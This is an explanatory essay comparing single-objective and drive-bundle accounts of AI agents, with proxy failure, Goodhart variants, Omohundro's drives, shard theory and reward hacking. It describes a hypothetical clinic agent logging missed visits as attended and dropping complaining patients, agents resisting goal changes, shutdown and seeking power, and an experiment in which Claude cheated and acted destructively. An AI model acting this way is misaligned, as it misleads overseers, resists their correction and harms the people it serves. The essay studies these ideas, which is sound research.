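# Single objective or bundle of drives: how capable AI agents choose, and when their proxies fail

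## What an objective, a drive and a proxy are

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps, such as reading messages or running other software, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. Researchers disagree about how such a program will make choices as it gets more capable. Some expect it to behave as if it ranked every possible outcome on a single scale and pursued the highest-ranked one. Others expect it to stay closer to an animal or a person, with several conflicting tendencies whose relative strength depends on the situation.

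The difference matters mostly for prediction. If one scale governs everything the agent does, someone who knows the scale can roughly predict what the agent will do in an untested situation. If several tendencies share control, they need to know each tendency and how strong it is in that situation, and good behaviour in one setting is weaker evidence of good behaviour in the next.

An invented example helps distinguish the terms. A clinic hands its appointment book to an AI agent, which answers patients' messages, offers times, moves bookings and fills cancellations. The clinic scores the agent on the share of slots filled, because the booking software reports that number and because empty slots leave doctors idle. The clinic also wants short waits, accurate records and follow-up care for patients who need to come back, but none of these enters the score. For the first few months this hardly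 matters, because filling cancellations also means that people see a doctor sooner. Then the easy gains run out, and the agent finds other ways to raise its score. It gives follow-up visits lower priority because they depend on test results that arrive late, while routine check-ups for healthy, punctual patients fill slots more dependably. It double-books to cover for patients who fail to turn up, so the waiting room overflows on days when everyone does. Eventually it starts logging missed visits as attended.

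### Objectives

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a precise version of the single scale. A *utility function* U gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent rarely knows for certain which outcome an action will bring, so it weights each outcome's utility by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

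This sum is the action's *expected utility*, and an expected-utility maximiser picks the action for which it is highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the case of a walker deciding about an umbrella. The chance of rain is 60%. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry while lugging an umbrella has 5, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Now change the three utilities to 2, 4 and 8. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, yet taking the umbrella now yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, and the advice flips. So the sizes of the gaps carry information, and not just the order. (Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, changes nothing.)

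An *objective* is a single scale on which an agent ranks all outcomes. A *maximiser* is an agent that picks, from all the options it can find, the one that scores highest on its objective. An agent shows *coherence* when its choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes.

An agent with one objective can want many things. *Utility function*, an explanatory entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, points out that an agent with a taste for chocolate ice cream does not eat it to obtain some further substance called utility. Utility is only a measure of how strongly the agent pursues ice cream relative to everything else it pursues. A clinic agent whose utility function adds up filled slots, short waits, accurate records and completed follow-ups, each with its own weight, has one objective with four terms. The terms form one objective because the weights determine how much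 of one the agent would give up for more of another. For example, it would let one follow-up lapse for some number of extra filled slots.

It is less clear that such exchange rates always exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if utility measures how much good an outcome contains, there may be no right answer to whether an ascetic monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's, yet assigning numbers to the two lives forces an answer. Most decision theorists now take utility to describe an agent's preferences instead. This avoids the question about goodness, but it doesn't settle whether a given agent's preferences are definite enough to describe this way.

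### Drives

The word "drive" comes from psychology. Ningjian (2024), in *Drive Theory*, traces it to the American psychologist Robert Woodworth, who used it for the tension created by a bodily need, which pushes an animal to act until it has met the need and restored its balance. Hunger, for example, weakens once the animal has eaten. AI researchers often use the word differently. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used it for tendencies that he predicted sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have, as by-products of having goals, unless someone deliberately counteracted them. One example is a tendency to improve themselves.

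Comparing the two views requires a sense of "drive" closer to the psychologists', without the bodily need. A *drive* is a tendency to pursue or avoid one kind of thing, and its strength can vary with the situation. A *bundle of drives* is several drives that together determine what the agent does, whether or not it weighs them on a fixed common scale. Suppose the clinic's agent has a drive to fill slots and another to placate whoever is writing to it. Late at night, when it rearranges next week's calendar and nobody is writing in, it fills slots aggressively. At ten in the morning, with an angry patient in the chat, it gives away a slot it would otherwise have protected. The relative weight of the two drives has changed. A sufficiently elaborate utility function could account for some of that change by counting the presence of an angry patient as part of the outcome, which is one reason the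 two views are harder to tell apart than they seem.

### Proxies, and what training leaves behind

A *proxy* is a measurable or learned stand-in for what someone wants. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why people, institutions and brains can rarely do without one. Many goals cannot be observed directly. Nobody can foresee all the consequences of rewarding a behaviour. And anything that must choose consistently between options must rank them, which pushes it towards a single number even when the goal does not reduce to one.

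The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, distinguishes three ways a proxy can depart from the goal. It can track only some of the features that matter, track all of them but weight them too simply, or track something that has no value in itself but happens to correlate with what matters. The number of slots filled is a proxy of the first kind if a full calendar is one of several things the clinic values for their own sake. It is a proxy of the third kind if the clinic cares about a full calendar only as a sign that patients are getting treatment.

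An agent may end up pursuing something other than the proxy its developers or users chose, such as the clinic's measure. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal parameters so that its behaviour scores better on some measure. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) call the assumption that the finished model pursues that measure the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. They argue that it fails in practice for three reasons statisticians have long known about. The model may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour, training may stop short of the best behaviour the model could represent, and training uses a finite sample of situations that never quite matches the conditions in which the model will be used.

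A single misclassified photograph refutes the assumption if it is taken strictly. The finite sample is the more interesting problem because it changes what training pushes the model towards. Maier and colleagues cite a vision model that learns to recognise insects from natural photographs, then fails on insects against unusual backgrounds because it has learned to associate foliage with the insect class. Foliage and insects appeared together in training, so recognising either could earn the same score. Similarly, a clinic agent might have learned to pursue either "slot filled" or "slot shows green on the dashboard at six o'clock" if the two always coincided in training.

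There are thus two gaps, one between what the clinic wants and what it scores, and one between what it scores and what the trained agent pursues. AI safety researchers often call them *outer* and *inner misalignment*. A perfect measure would close the first gap but could leave the second. The training score is usually a single number, but because of the second gap, the trained agent may not rank outcomes on a single scale. Evolution, for example, selected animals for more or less one quantity, reproductive success, and produced several drives, including hunger, fear and curiosity.

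### Three questions that come apart

Saying that an agent wants something means only that its choices tend to bring that thing about across a range of situations. How many things an agent wants, whether they are the right things, and how hard it searches for ways to get them are separate questions under these definitions. People who argue about AI risk often answer all three at once by picturing a machine that wants a single wrong thing and searches without limit for ways to get it.

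Counting goals would not identify which of the following four clinic agents cause trouble. The first has one incomplete goal, to fill appointment slots. For each slot, it calls the first three names on the waiting list and gives up if nobody answers. Because it barely searches, the worst it does is leave some slots empty. The second carefully balances a hundred goals and checks every possible arrangement of bookings, staff hours and reminder messages before choosing the best. If those goals leave out patients' privacy, and some arrangement does slightly better on them by sacrificing privacy, the agent will probably find it. The third searches just as thoroughly, but its only goal is for every allergy on file to be correct, which is all the clinic asked of it. The fourth acts on a mix of habits, flattering patients, skipping long forms and copying last week's calendar. It makes the clinic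 worse even though it does little searching.

In real systems the three answers may well be related, since training that rewards harder search might also change what an agent pursues. But that is a claim about the effects of training, and it needs evidence.

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard and how widely an agent, or a training process, searches for high-scoring options. A wider search makes errors in the score matter more, even when the errors are random. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on a site for explanations of AI alignment, gives an example. An agent considers ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and its estimates of them are typically off by about $2. The other five would each lose $20, but its estimates of those are typically off by $100. No estimate is biased, but the agent will probably pick a losing action, because at least one of the five less accurate estimates is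 likely to be far above $10. Adding more such actions makes this mistake more likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for what happens when the number being maximised is a proxy for human values. The search then tends to favour options that the proxy overrates, even if the agent intends no harm. According to the entry, nobody has convincingly explained exactly when this happens. An agent that stopped at the first good enough option would search less, but whether that makes it safer is disputed.

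### How proxies fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government uses them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Economists, sociologists and biologists had their own names for much the same thing. In a *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* article published online in June 2023, John and colleagues proposed the term *proxy failure* to cover them all.

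John and colleagues open with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials, afraid of plague, paid a bounty for each rat's tail. Residents delivered tails by the thousand. Tailless rats soon appeared around the city, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some people began farming rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended they let the rats go, and the population surged. From such cases, John and colleagues argue that pressure towards failure arises when rewards or selection depend on the proxy and there are many ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal. This can happen without anyone intending it, but other aims can hold it back. A rat-catcher who also feared the plague would have had a reason not to breed rats. In a bundle of drives, a second drive might similarly restrain the first, though it might equally be another wrong drive. John and colleagues also expect failure to be more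 likely in more complex systems, but they say this has not yet been rigorously tested.

John and colleagues use "failure" for any divergence between proxy and goal, even a partial one. Neth uses the term more strictly, for cases where pushing the proxy up eventually lowers true value. Both happen at the clinic, where extra filled slots at some point stop helping patients and later start to hurt them. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, objects that John and colleagues lack a fully general account, because whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how wide a view of the system the observer takes. An investor paid per visit, for example, might see no failure in the clinic's full calendar.

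As for how the link between proxy and goal breaks, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms.

In *regressional* failure, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so picking a high score means picking partly for lucky noise. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, an option that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5. *New paper* (2018), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses basketball as an example. Height helps, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably lose to the best player, whom the summary lists at 6′3″.

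An *extremal* failure happens when a proxy tracked the goal over the range where someone checked, but strong optimization pushes it outside that range. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, and anyone who uses its readings to predict storm damage will then underestimate the damage from the worst storms.

In a *causal* failure, someone raises the proxy by means other than advancing the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering them in the register, but the pupils know no more than before.

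In *adversarial* cases, another party with different aims responds to the measure. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money.

The regressional effect is the mildest of the four, but Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as the one that only an exact measure can avoid. Arbital's entry credits Garrabrant with observing that in the simplest case, where proxy and goal are positively correlated and have a joint normal distribution, choosing the highest proxy score is still the best way to get a high true value, though that value will be lower than the score suggests. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of the scheme, argues that this should not count as Goodhart's law. With the other three effects, optimising the proxy can leave someone worse off than not optimising it. Manheim and Garrabrant expect all four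 to matter more as optimisation power grows.

They also point out that the mechanisms often occur together. In the clinic, the same false entry can be either of two kinds of failure, depending on who makes it. The failure is causal if the manager, who set the measure, tampers with it by logging missed visits as attended. If the AI agent makes the entry to raise its score, the failure is a version of the cobra story, because the agent is a second party with an aim of its own.

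## The case that a capable agent acts as if it had one objective

An AI system can end up acting as if it had a single objective even if nobody programmed one into it. People who hold this view can accept that a system may start out with a mix of tendencies. Some expect the system to make these tendencies consistent as it becomes more capable. Others think the mix makes little difference to anyone whose interests it leaves out.

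### Why a self-improving system would put its goals in order

Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* is an influential early version of the argument. He considers any system that pursues a goal and can alter its own software or hardware, whatever its design. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he says that neural nets, theorem provers and genetic algorithms all face the same pressures.

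The pressures exist because a change to the system itself affects everything it does afterwards. A better learning algorithm keeps helping, so the system has a strong reason to improve itself. But a change that slightly shifts its goals also lasts, and the result could be terrible by the standard of its present goals. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them.

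So the system needs to identify its goals before it changes anything. This may be hard if its builders left the goals implicit in a complicated program. Suppose the clinic's agent is gentle with angry patients only because it rereads each conversation before it moves a booking. A faster version that skipped the rereading would no longer be gentle. To keep its later versions gentle, the agent should record that goal separately.

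Once an agent has recorded several goals, it has to compare them. A robot that likes both chess and checkers must weigh one against the other whenever it could play either. Omohundro's solution is a utility function. He relies on a theorem from economics that an agent whose choices don't maximise expected utility can lose resources without getting anything it values in return. For instance, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving from one city to the next forever.

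Omohundro answers the possible objection that animals and people have long lived with conflicting drives by arguing that evolution and markets create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that competitors already exploit. A system that can study its own design could look for all its possible weaknesses and fix those that take little enough effort to fix. He also says that irrational behaviour in a whole system often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational on their own. That is a fair description of some bundles of drives, and Omohundro regards it as a fault to repair.

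Omohundro expects a system to protect its utility function once it has settled on one. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), his chess robot resists having checkers added to its goals because it would then play less chess. The objective may therefore have many terms, but at some point the system stops accepting new ones. Omohundro allows a few odd exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a taste for revenge and shows it to its rivals to deter them.

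To do this, the system must be able to inspect its own workings, predict how a change would affect its later choices, and make the change. Omohundro doubts that developers could prevent self-modification for long. Even if they gave the system a revulsion against modifying itself, he expects the system to get around this, perhaps by building another agent to do the work. But he seems to assume part of his conclusion here. If the revulsion is one of the system's own drives, it isn't clear why the system would treat it as an obstacle unless another goal already overrides it.

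Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, consider it nearly certain that an AI system of some ordinary design *could* develop as Omohundro describes, but they think more assumptions are needed to show that it very likely *would*. A utility maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what it includes. An agent that isn't yet a maximiser might therefore refuse to become one, for fear of losing something it had failed to write down. Omohundro can't easily dismiss this objection, because his own premise is that an agent will study its goals carefully before modifying itself, and turning those goals into a utility function is one such modification.

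Armstrong and colleagues add that inconsistency may do little harm in practice. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they don't usually lose money to blatant tricks again and again. The researchers still find Omohundro's model useful in the way supply and demand curves are. Designers can start from the simplified agent and work out how a real system would differ.

### Paperclips, staples and everything else

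The best-known agent with a single objective is the paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* gives it a utility function proportional to the number of paperclips and to how long each one lasts. Critics often take it as a prediction that AI systems will be obsessed with one thing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, made a version of that criticism in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

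Yudkowsky had already rejected this reading in a social media post, which MIRI circulated again after Amodei's essay came out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his reply to Amodei. Yudkowsky wrote that the "number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything," where "It" is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He says he gave it one goal only to keep the explanation short, and that the results would be exactly the same if it wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred things.

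Suppose an agent has 100 kilograms of steel, and each kilogram makes either one box of paperclips or one box of staples. The agent gets 2 points for each box of paperclips and 3 for each box of staples. It gains a point for every kilogram it moves from paperclips to staples, so it makes 100 boxes of staples and no paperclips. Its objective has two terms, but anyone watching would think it cared only about staples. If it could also make clocks worth 1,000 points per kilogram, it would make only clocks.

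Now suppose returns diminish, so that each doubling of the number of boxes is worth the same amount. The score becomes 2 ln *p* + 3 ln *s*, where *p* and *s* are the kilograms of steel that go into paperclips and staples, and ln is the natural logarithm. One more kilogram adds about 2/*p* points as paperclips or 3/*s* points as staples. The agent scores highest when these gains are equal, at 40 kilograms of paperclips and 60 of staples.

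Yudkowsky mentions terms that level off at different rates. These can bring back something close to a single goal as the agent gains resources. Suppose an agent's score is ln *p* + √*s*, where *p* and *s* are the kilograms of steel it uses for paperclips and staples, so the returns on paperclips diminish faster. With 100 kilograms of steel, the agent uses 18% for paperclips, but with a million kilograms it uses only 0.2%.

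| Score | Steel available | Paperclips | Staples | Public parks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*p* + 3*s* | 100 kg | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 ln *p* + 3 ln *s* | 100 kg | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| ln *p* + √*s* | 100 kg | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| ln *p* + √*s* | 1,000,000 kg | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% |

Parks get nothing in any row because none of the formulas include them. So Yudkowsky is right about things the agent's goals leave out, but his claim of identical results doesn't hold for the mix of things on the list.

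The mix matters a good deal if the list includes people's interests with a small weight. If parks have a weight of 0.005 and points add up, as in the first row, parks still get nothing, because the same steel earns more points as staples. With logarithmic returns, as in the second row, parks get 0.005 out of a total weight of 5.005, or about a tenth of one per cent. If the agent controlled a planet, that share could be enough to build many parks.

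The calculation also depends on what the agent can reach. An agent that can use only the steel delivered to it does no harm to the park next door, but one that can collect its own steel may take the park's railings. Yudkowsky has in mind an agent that can get at nearly everything, though it doesn't need to search through every possible action. According to his entry on the paperclip maximiser, the essential point is that it always prefers, among the actions it has evaluated, the one it expects to yield the most paperclips.

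A separate question is whether people would be on the list at all. In the same post, Yudkowsky says there is practically no chance that any of a hundred uncontrolled goals would be a future full of beings who have fun and care about each other. He says the same of ten goals or a thousand, and argues that a hundred monkeys at typewriters are, for practical purposes, no likelier than one to produce Shakespeare. If each goal independently had one chance in a billion of being the right kind, the chance that at least one of a hundred was right would be about one in ten million, and he would be right. But if each had one chance in a hundred, it would be 63%.

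So the number of goals is irrelevant only if the chance for each one is tiny. AI models learn from human writing, which ought to raise that chance. Yudkowsky answers that monkeys who followed the letter patterns of English would be vastly more likely to type Shakespeare than monkeys typing at random, but they still never would. This shows that a chance can rise greatly and remain negligible, but it doesn't show how large the chance is for an AI model.

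### Why a few humanlike drives might not be enough

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider a more hopeful case in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose an AI picks up billions of preferences from its surroundings, including one for free people to get what they want. It might then spend a billionth of the universe's resources on that preference, much as the logarithmic agent spends a little steel on parks.

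Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it, partly because preferences distort one another. People who want to preserve nature might get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI with its own strange versions of curiosity and conservationism might likewise preserve humans but alter them to suit itself. The calculation with parks leaves this problem out, because it treats each goal as a separate term and assumes that any resources the agent puts into parks produce the kind of park people like. At the clinic, an agent with one drive to fill slots and another to keep patients content could satisfy both by quietly dropping the patients who complain.

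Even without distortion, an AI could interpret "free people getting what they want" in many ways. It might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these cases as illustrations, not predictions. They conclude that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target, and that a near miss could be catastrophic. They say even an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might repeat the same "best" day forever, although they don't expect anyone to get that close and then fail.

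A list of bad outcomes doesn't show how rare good ones are. *IABIED Book Review* compares the book's reasoning to being confident that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing which number will win. That confidence makes sense if humane goals are as rare among the results of training as winning tickets are in a lottery. Their rarity among all possible goals doesn't establish this, because training isn't a random draw from them. The review also notes that the book doesn't seem to mention existing experiments in which trained systems learned unintended goals, though these would help its case.

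Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody would have to list every human value and give each one a weight, because an AI could in principle have a goal that refers to whatever people are trying to achieve. They think current training methods are too crude to instil such a goal reliably, but the difficulty needn't grow with each additional thing that people value.

They are concerned with an AI that can reshape the world and cut people out of its decisions. An AI that cares in slightly the wrong way should do less damage while people can still refuse or correct what it does. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, argues that the book's core case doesn't depend on AI gaining this power quickly through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

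### Complexity as a way of coping with limits

Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that psychological complexity is the best way to understand current AI models. But he makes the bolder claim that this complexity is a way of coping with limitations, and he expects it to disappear as they do. He thinks a sufficiently advanced AI would "get over it" and act more or less optimally. He says the same happens to people who become advanced enough in a narrow field.

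A new receptionist at the clinic might follow a rule never to double-book before lunch, because working out when double-booking is safe takes too long. An agent that could predict each patient's chance of turning up would not need the rule. Mowshowitz's claim is plausible for habits like this one, which make up for a lack of knowledge or time.

The argument is less convincing for things an agent wants for their own sake. With better predictions, the receptionist would know how upset a patient will be, but not how much that matters compared with an empty slot. Mowshowitz's comparison with human experts has a similar weakness, because many narrow fields have a score, and people who improve at such a field naturally get closer to maximising it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that financial traders are probably the people closest to expected-utility maximisers, but only at work. A trader who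 has given up every bad habit with money still has to decide how much time at home matters compared with work.

Mowshowitz also assumes very powerful search. An agent that acts optimally has to find the best option. Omohundro accepts that real systems can only approximate this, since calculating the expected utility of every action would take too much computation. A highly capable agent may therefore still use some shortcuts, even if it uses far fewer than a person does.

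### Why power suits a mixture of goals

Mowshowitz also makes an argument that doesn't depend on his claim about complexity. He says that power is useful for any goal it does not directly contradict, and especially useful to an agent unsure what its ultimate goal will be. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, had already listed self-preservation and acquiring resources among the drives he expected self-improvement to produce, along with efficiency and creativity. A chess robot can't play chess after someone turns it off, and extra energy or matter helps with almost any goal.

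All the agents in the table would take free steel if offered it, although they would use it differently. So would an agent whose drives have no common scale. If more steel serves both its drive for paperclips and its drive for staples, it has a reason to take the steel whichever drive is stronger that day. The one-objective view could therefore be wrong about how capable agents choose and still be right that they would compete with people for resources. Mowshowitz goes further and expects even an agent that follows virtues or rules, rather than judging actions purely by their consequences, to want more power within the limits its rules set.

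For any of this to happen, the agent must look far enough ahead to see that getting steel now will let it make staples later, and it must have some way to get the steel. A strong aversion to acting without permission would also rule out many ways of gaining power, and a satiable drive gives the agent no reason to collect more than is needed to satisfy it. Armstrong and colleagues point out that seeking resources is a problem only if the agent does it dangerously, which they call plausible but unproven.

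How much risk an agent would take to get more resources also depends on the shape of its objective. With 100 kilograms of steel, the agent that splits its steel 40 to 60 gains about 0.05 points from one more kilogram. With a million kilograms, it gains about 0.000005 points, so even a slight risk of losing what it has could deter it from seeking more. The agent that makes only staples gains 3 points from another kilogram no matter how much steel it has.

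## The case that a capable agent remains a bundle of drives

Mowshowitz expects an AI system's mixed motives to disappear along with its limitations. People who expect the motives to stay mixed tend to argue from how training works. Training changes a model gradually, in response to what it was doing in particular situations, and nothing in that process obviously requires the model to end up ranking its options on a single scale.

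### How reward could produce drives

*Shard Theory*, a series of online posts by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), gives a detailed account of how this could happen. It began as a theory about people, and AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, describes it as focusing on what AI training has in common with the learning a person does in one lifetime.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a friend's smile activating the reward centre in someone's brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Working out which thoughts those were is called *credit assignment*. After many such events, the person has a lasting tendency to seek out friends, which becomes active in situations like the ones that formed it. Pope and Turner call this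 tendency a *shard*, meaning a drive that formed in this way.

Drives of this kind can affect plans as well as immediate actions. Alex Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, imagines a schoolboy whose mother has somehow given him a drive to work hard. Before class, his friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. He likes both his friends and the game, but he predicts that if he stays, he will daydream through maths. This time, his drive to work hard outweighs his desire to stay, so he asks one of them about a homework problem and starts walking away. The drives active at that moment made some plans more likely and others less so, without him calculating the total value of each possible morning.

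If the clinic rewarded its agent for filling a cancelled slot, training would strengthen whatever the agent had just been doing. That might include checking the waiting list, writing a polite message and choosing a patient who usually replies within minutes. Each could become a separate drive with its own triggers, even though the clinic gave a single reward.

### Reward as a cause

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a numerical reward, and is changed so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward changes an agent but is not necessarily what the agent pursues. He thinks textbooks confuse the two when they say, as they often do, that the agent's job is to maximise reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it would reliably choose the reward when it had to choose between getting the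 reward and finishing the task.

Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot is probably processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens routines for finding rubbish and putting it away. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but that would train it to press buttons, and it would then put away less rubbish. A robot that can foresee this has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks people likewise usually avoid stimulating their own reward systems directly because they already care about other things, such as their dogs. Omohundro's chess robot resists an interest in checkers for a similar reason.

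Some learning algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to find the behaviour that earns the most reward, but Turner argues that these guarantees rely on conditions no real agent meets. In one such algorithm, the value of a rewarding situation spreads back to every situation that could lead to it, so if there were an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world, the agent would eventually set off to get it. But the algorithm has to take account of every option, and a real agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself.

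When developers select agents for high reward, an agent that pursues something that always accompanies reward does as well as one that pursues reward itself, much as the vision model could score well by recognising foliage instead of insects. Such selection therefore isn't enough to show that agents pursue reward either.

Turner limits the argument to training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without the agent searching through predicted consequences. He suspects that the key factor is how much an agent searches while it acts. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent built explicitly to maximise reward, would do so. In 2025 he qualified the argument further because a language model has read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore think about reward early on, and training may then strengthen those thoughts. He says the matter has to be settled by evidence.

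The argument is consistent with models cheating. In a later post, Turner says reward hacking nearly always involves an unintended solution, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program. A model can do that without caring about reward for its own sake.

Turner's argument is another reason not to infer a single objective from a single training score, but he hasn't shown that a trained agent will have many drives. The robot might care only about putting rubbish away, in which case it would have one objective other than reward.

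### Wanting diamonds and wanting a high grade

Turner also thinks that an agent with drives of its own would be less vulnerable to proxy failure than many designs for safe AI. His usual example is an AI meant to produce diamonds. Its designers can't test every plan in the real world, so they build a *grader*, which predicts how many diamonds a plan will yield, and an *actor*, which looks for the plan with the highest grade.

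The grader is a proxy that will be wrong about some plans. An actor that cares only about grades has reason to look for those plans, because a plan the grader overrates can score higher than any plan that really yields diamonds. The designers therefore need a grader that is right about every plan the actor could come up with. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor as intelligent as the grader, and about 90% confident that nobody will even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

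His next premise is that an agent can plan without having this motive. Someone choosing a holiday may think of three places, ask which feels best and book it. They use their feelings to judge the plans, but they don't search for the plan that would produce the strongest possible feeling. Similarly, the schoolboy wants to work hard. If he wanted his mother to *judge* that he was working hard, he would gain by fooling her.

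The last premise is that a capable agent can choose what to think about. Suppose the diamond-making AI considers imagining, in detail, a brilliant manipulator who might talk it into a worthless plan. It can predict that this would probably lead to fewer diamonds, so its drive to make diamonds weighs against imagining the manipulator. The agent will still misjudge some plans, but it won't search for the ones it would misjudge most badly.

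If all this is right, an agent at the clinic that wants the manager's approval will probably look for schedules that impress her, including ones whose problems she can't see. If the agent instead wants patients to get treatment, it may also ask what she thinks, but a schedule that merely looks good won't help it get them treated.

Turner accepts that searching every plan for the highest score isn't always dangerous. If a grader gives a score of 1 to one exact way of sitting in a chair and chewing gum, and 0 to everything else, there is nothing to exploit. His claim is about agents that have to find plans their designers couldn't have written themselves. He also accepts that other people could fool the schoolboy by feeding him carefully chosen misinformation.

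But considering only a few plans gives little protection by itself. If the agent is very good at generating plans that its own judgement will favour, it has done most of the search before it compares them.

More importantly, Turner's argument does not show that training gives the agent the drive its designers intended. The agent protects whatever drive it has. A clinic agent that had learned to want green slots on the dashboard would take care not to fool itself about which slots were green, but it might see a false attendance record as a clever way to get more of them.

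### The dispute over the diamond maximiser

Turner proposes that developers close that gap by taking a model that has already learned about the world and rewarding it when it collects diamonds, until it has a strong drive to get them.

Nate Soares argued in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022) that training only on diamonds would produce a simple robot that moves towards diamonds. To get a more intelligent agent, developers would have to put it in situations where thinking helps, and the rewards in those situations would strengthen other drives, such as a drive to understand the world. Even the diamond drive might come with a liking for glittering things or for being near diamonds.

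Soares thought the greatest trouble would come when the agent examined its own drives and tried to settle the conflicts between them. The result might depend heavily on how the agent did this, and the strongest drive wouldn't necessarily win. He gave the example of someone who loves mocking their opponents but feels slightly uneasy about it. After enough reflection, that person might keep the unease and lose the love of mockery.

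A comparison in Turner's essay provides part of a reply. He imagines two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white. He thinks both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent. An AI that cared about *evaluations* of diamonds would not. So a drive may not have to match the designers' intention exactly. This reply works for errors about which diamonds are best, but it helps less if the agent mainly likes being near diamonds, since it could then sit beside one forever.

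Turner's example of the rubbish robot suggests an answer to the worry about reflection. If an agent foresees losing a drive, that drive gives it a reason to prevent the loss. But shard theory holds that drives become active only in certain situations. The clinic's agent may be gentle whenever an angry patient writes to it, yet have no active drive towards gentleness at night, when it decides how to rewrite its own software. The drive would then give it no reason to stay gentle. Proponents of shard theory would need to explain why the drives people care about would be active during such decisions.

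### Characters learned from human writing

Amodei also expects AI models to have a mixture of motives, but he traces it to the vast amount of human writing they learn from. During *pre-training* on this writing, he says, a model picks up a wide range of humanlike motivations or "personas", meaning characters it can act as. Developers then shape its behaviour further in *post-training*, which he says is believed to select among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. Post-training can also teach a model how to do a task, so it needn't work out its methods from the goal alone.

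Amodei describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers told Claude, the company's AI model, not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated and went on to behave destructively in other ways, which Amodei interprets as Claude having decided it was a "bad person". When the researchers instead told it to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the environments, the wider bad behaviour stopped. If Claude had only learned a drive to cheat, it would be strange for permission to cheat to improve its behaviour elsewhere. The result fits Amodei's account better, although that explanation comes from his own company.

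A persona, however, can have a single objective rather than a bundle of drives. A model might learn from a novel about a saint, a thief and a miser who thinks only about money. If post-training selected the miser, the model would behave as if it had one objective. Amodei's evidence counts against the assumption that a model must begin with one narrow goal, but it doesn't show how unified the selected character will be.

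Amodei concedes that models' long-term coherence increases as they become more capable, because longer tasks require it. By coherence he means staying focused over time, which does not require choices that fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. A model could work on one program for a week and still be honest in some situations but not in others. But persistence makes a bad drive more dangerous, and Amodei expects some fraction of models' strange behaviours to be both persistent and destructive. For instance, a model might take a moral idea to an extreme, or conclude that it is in a video game that it wins by eliminating everyone else. He adds that a model could seek power simply because it had picked up a power-hungry personality.

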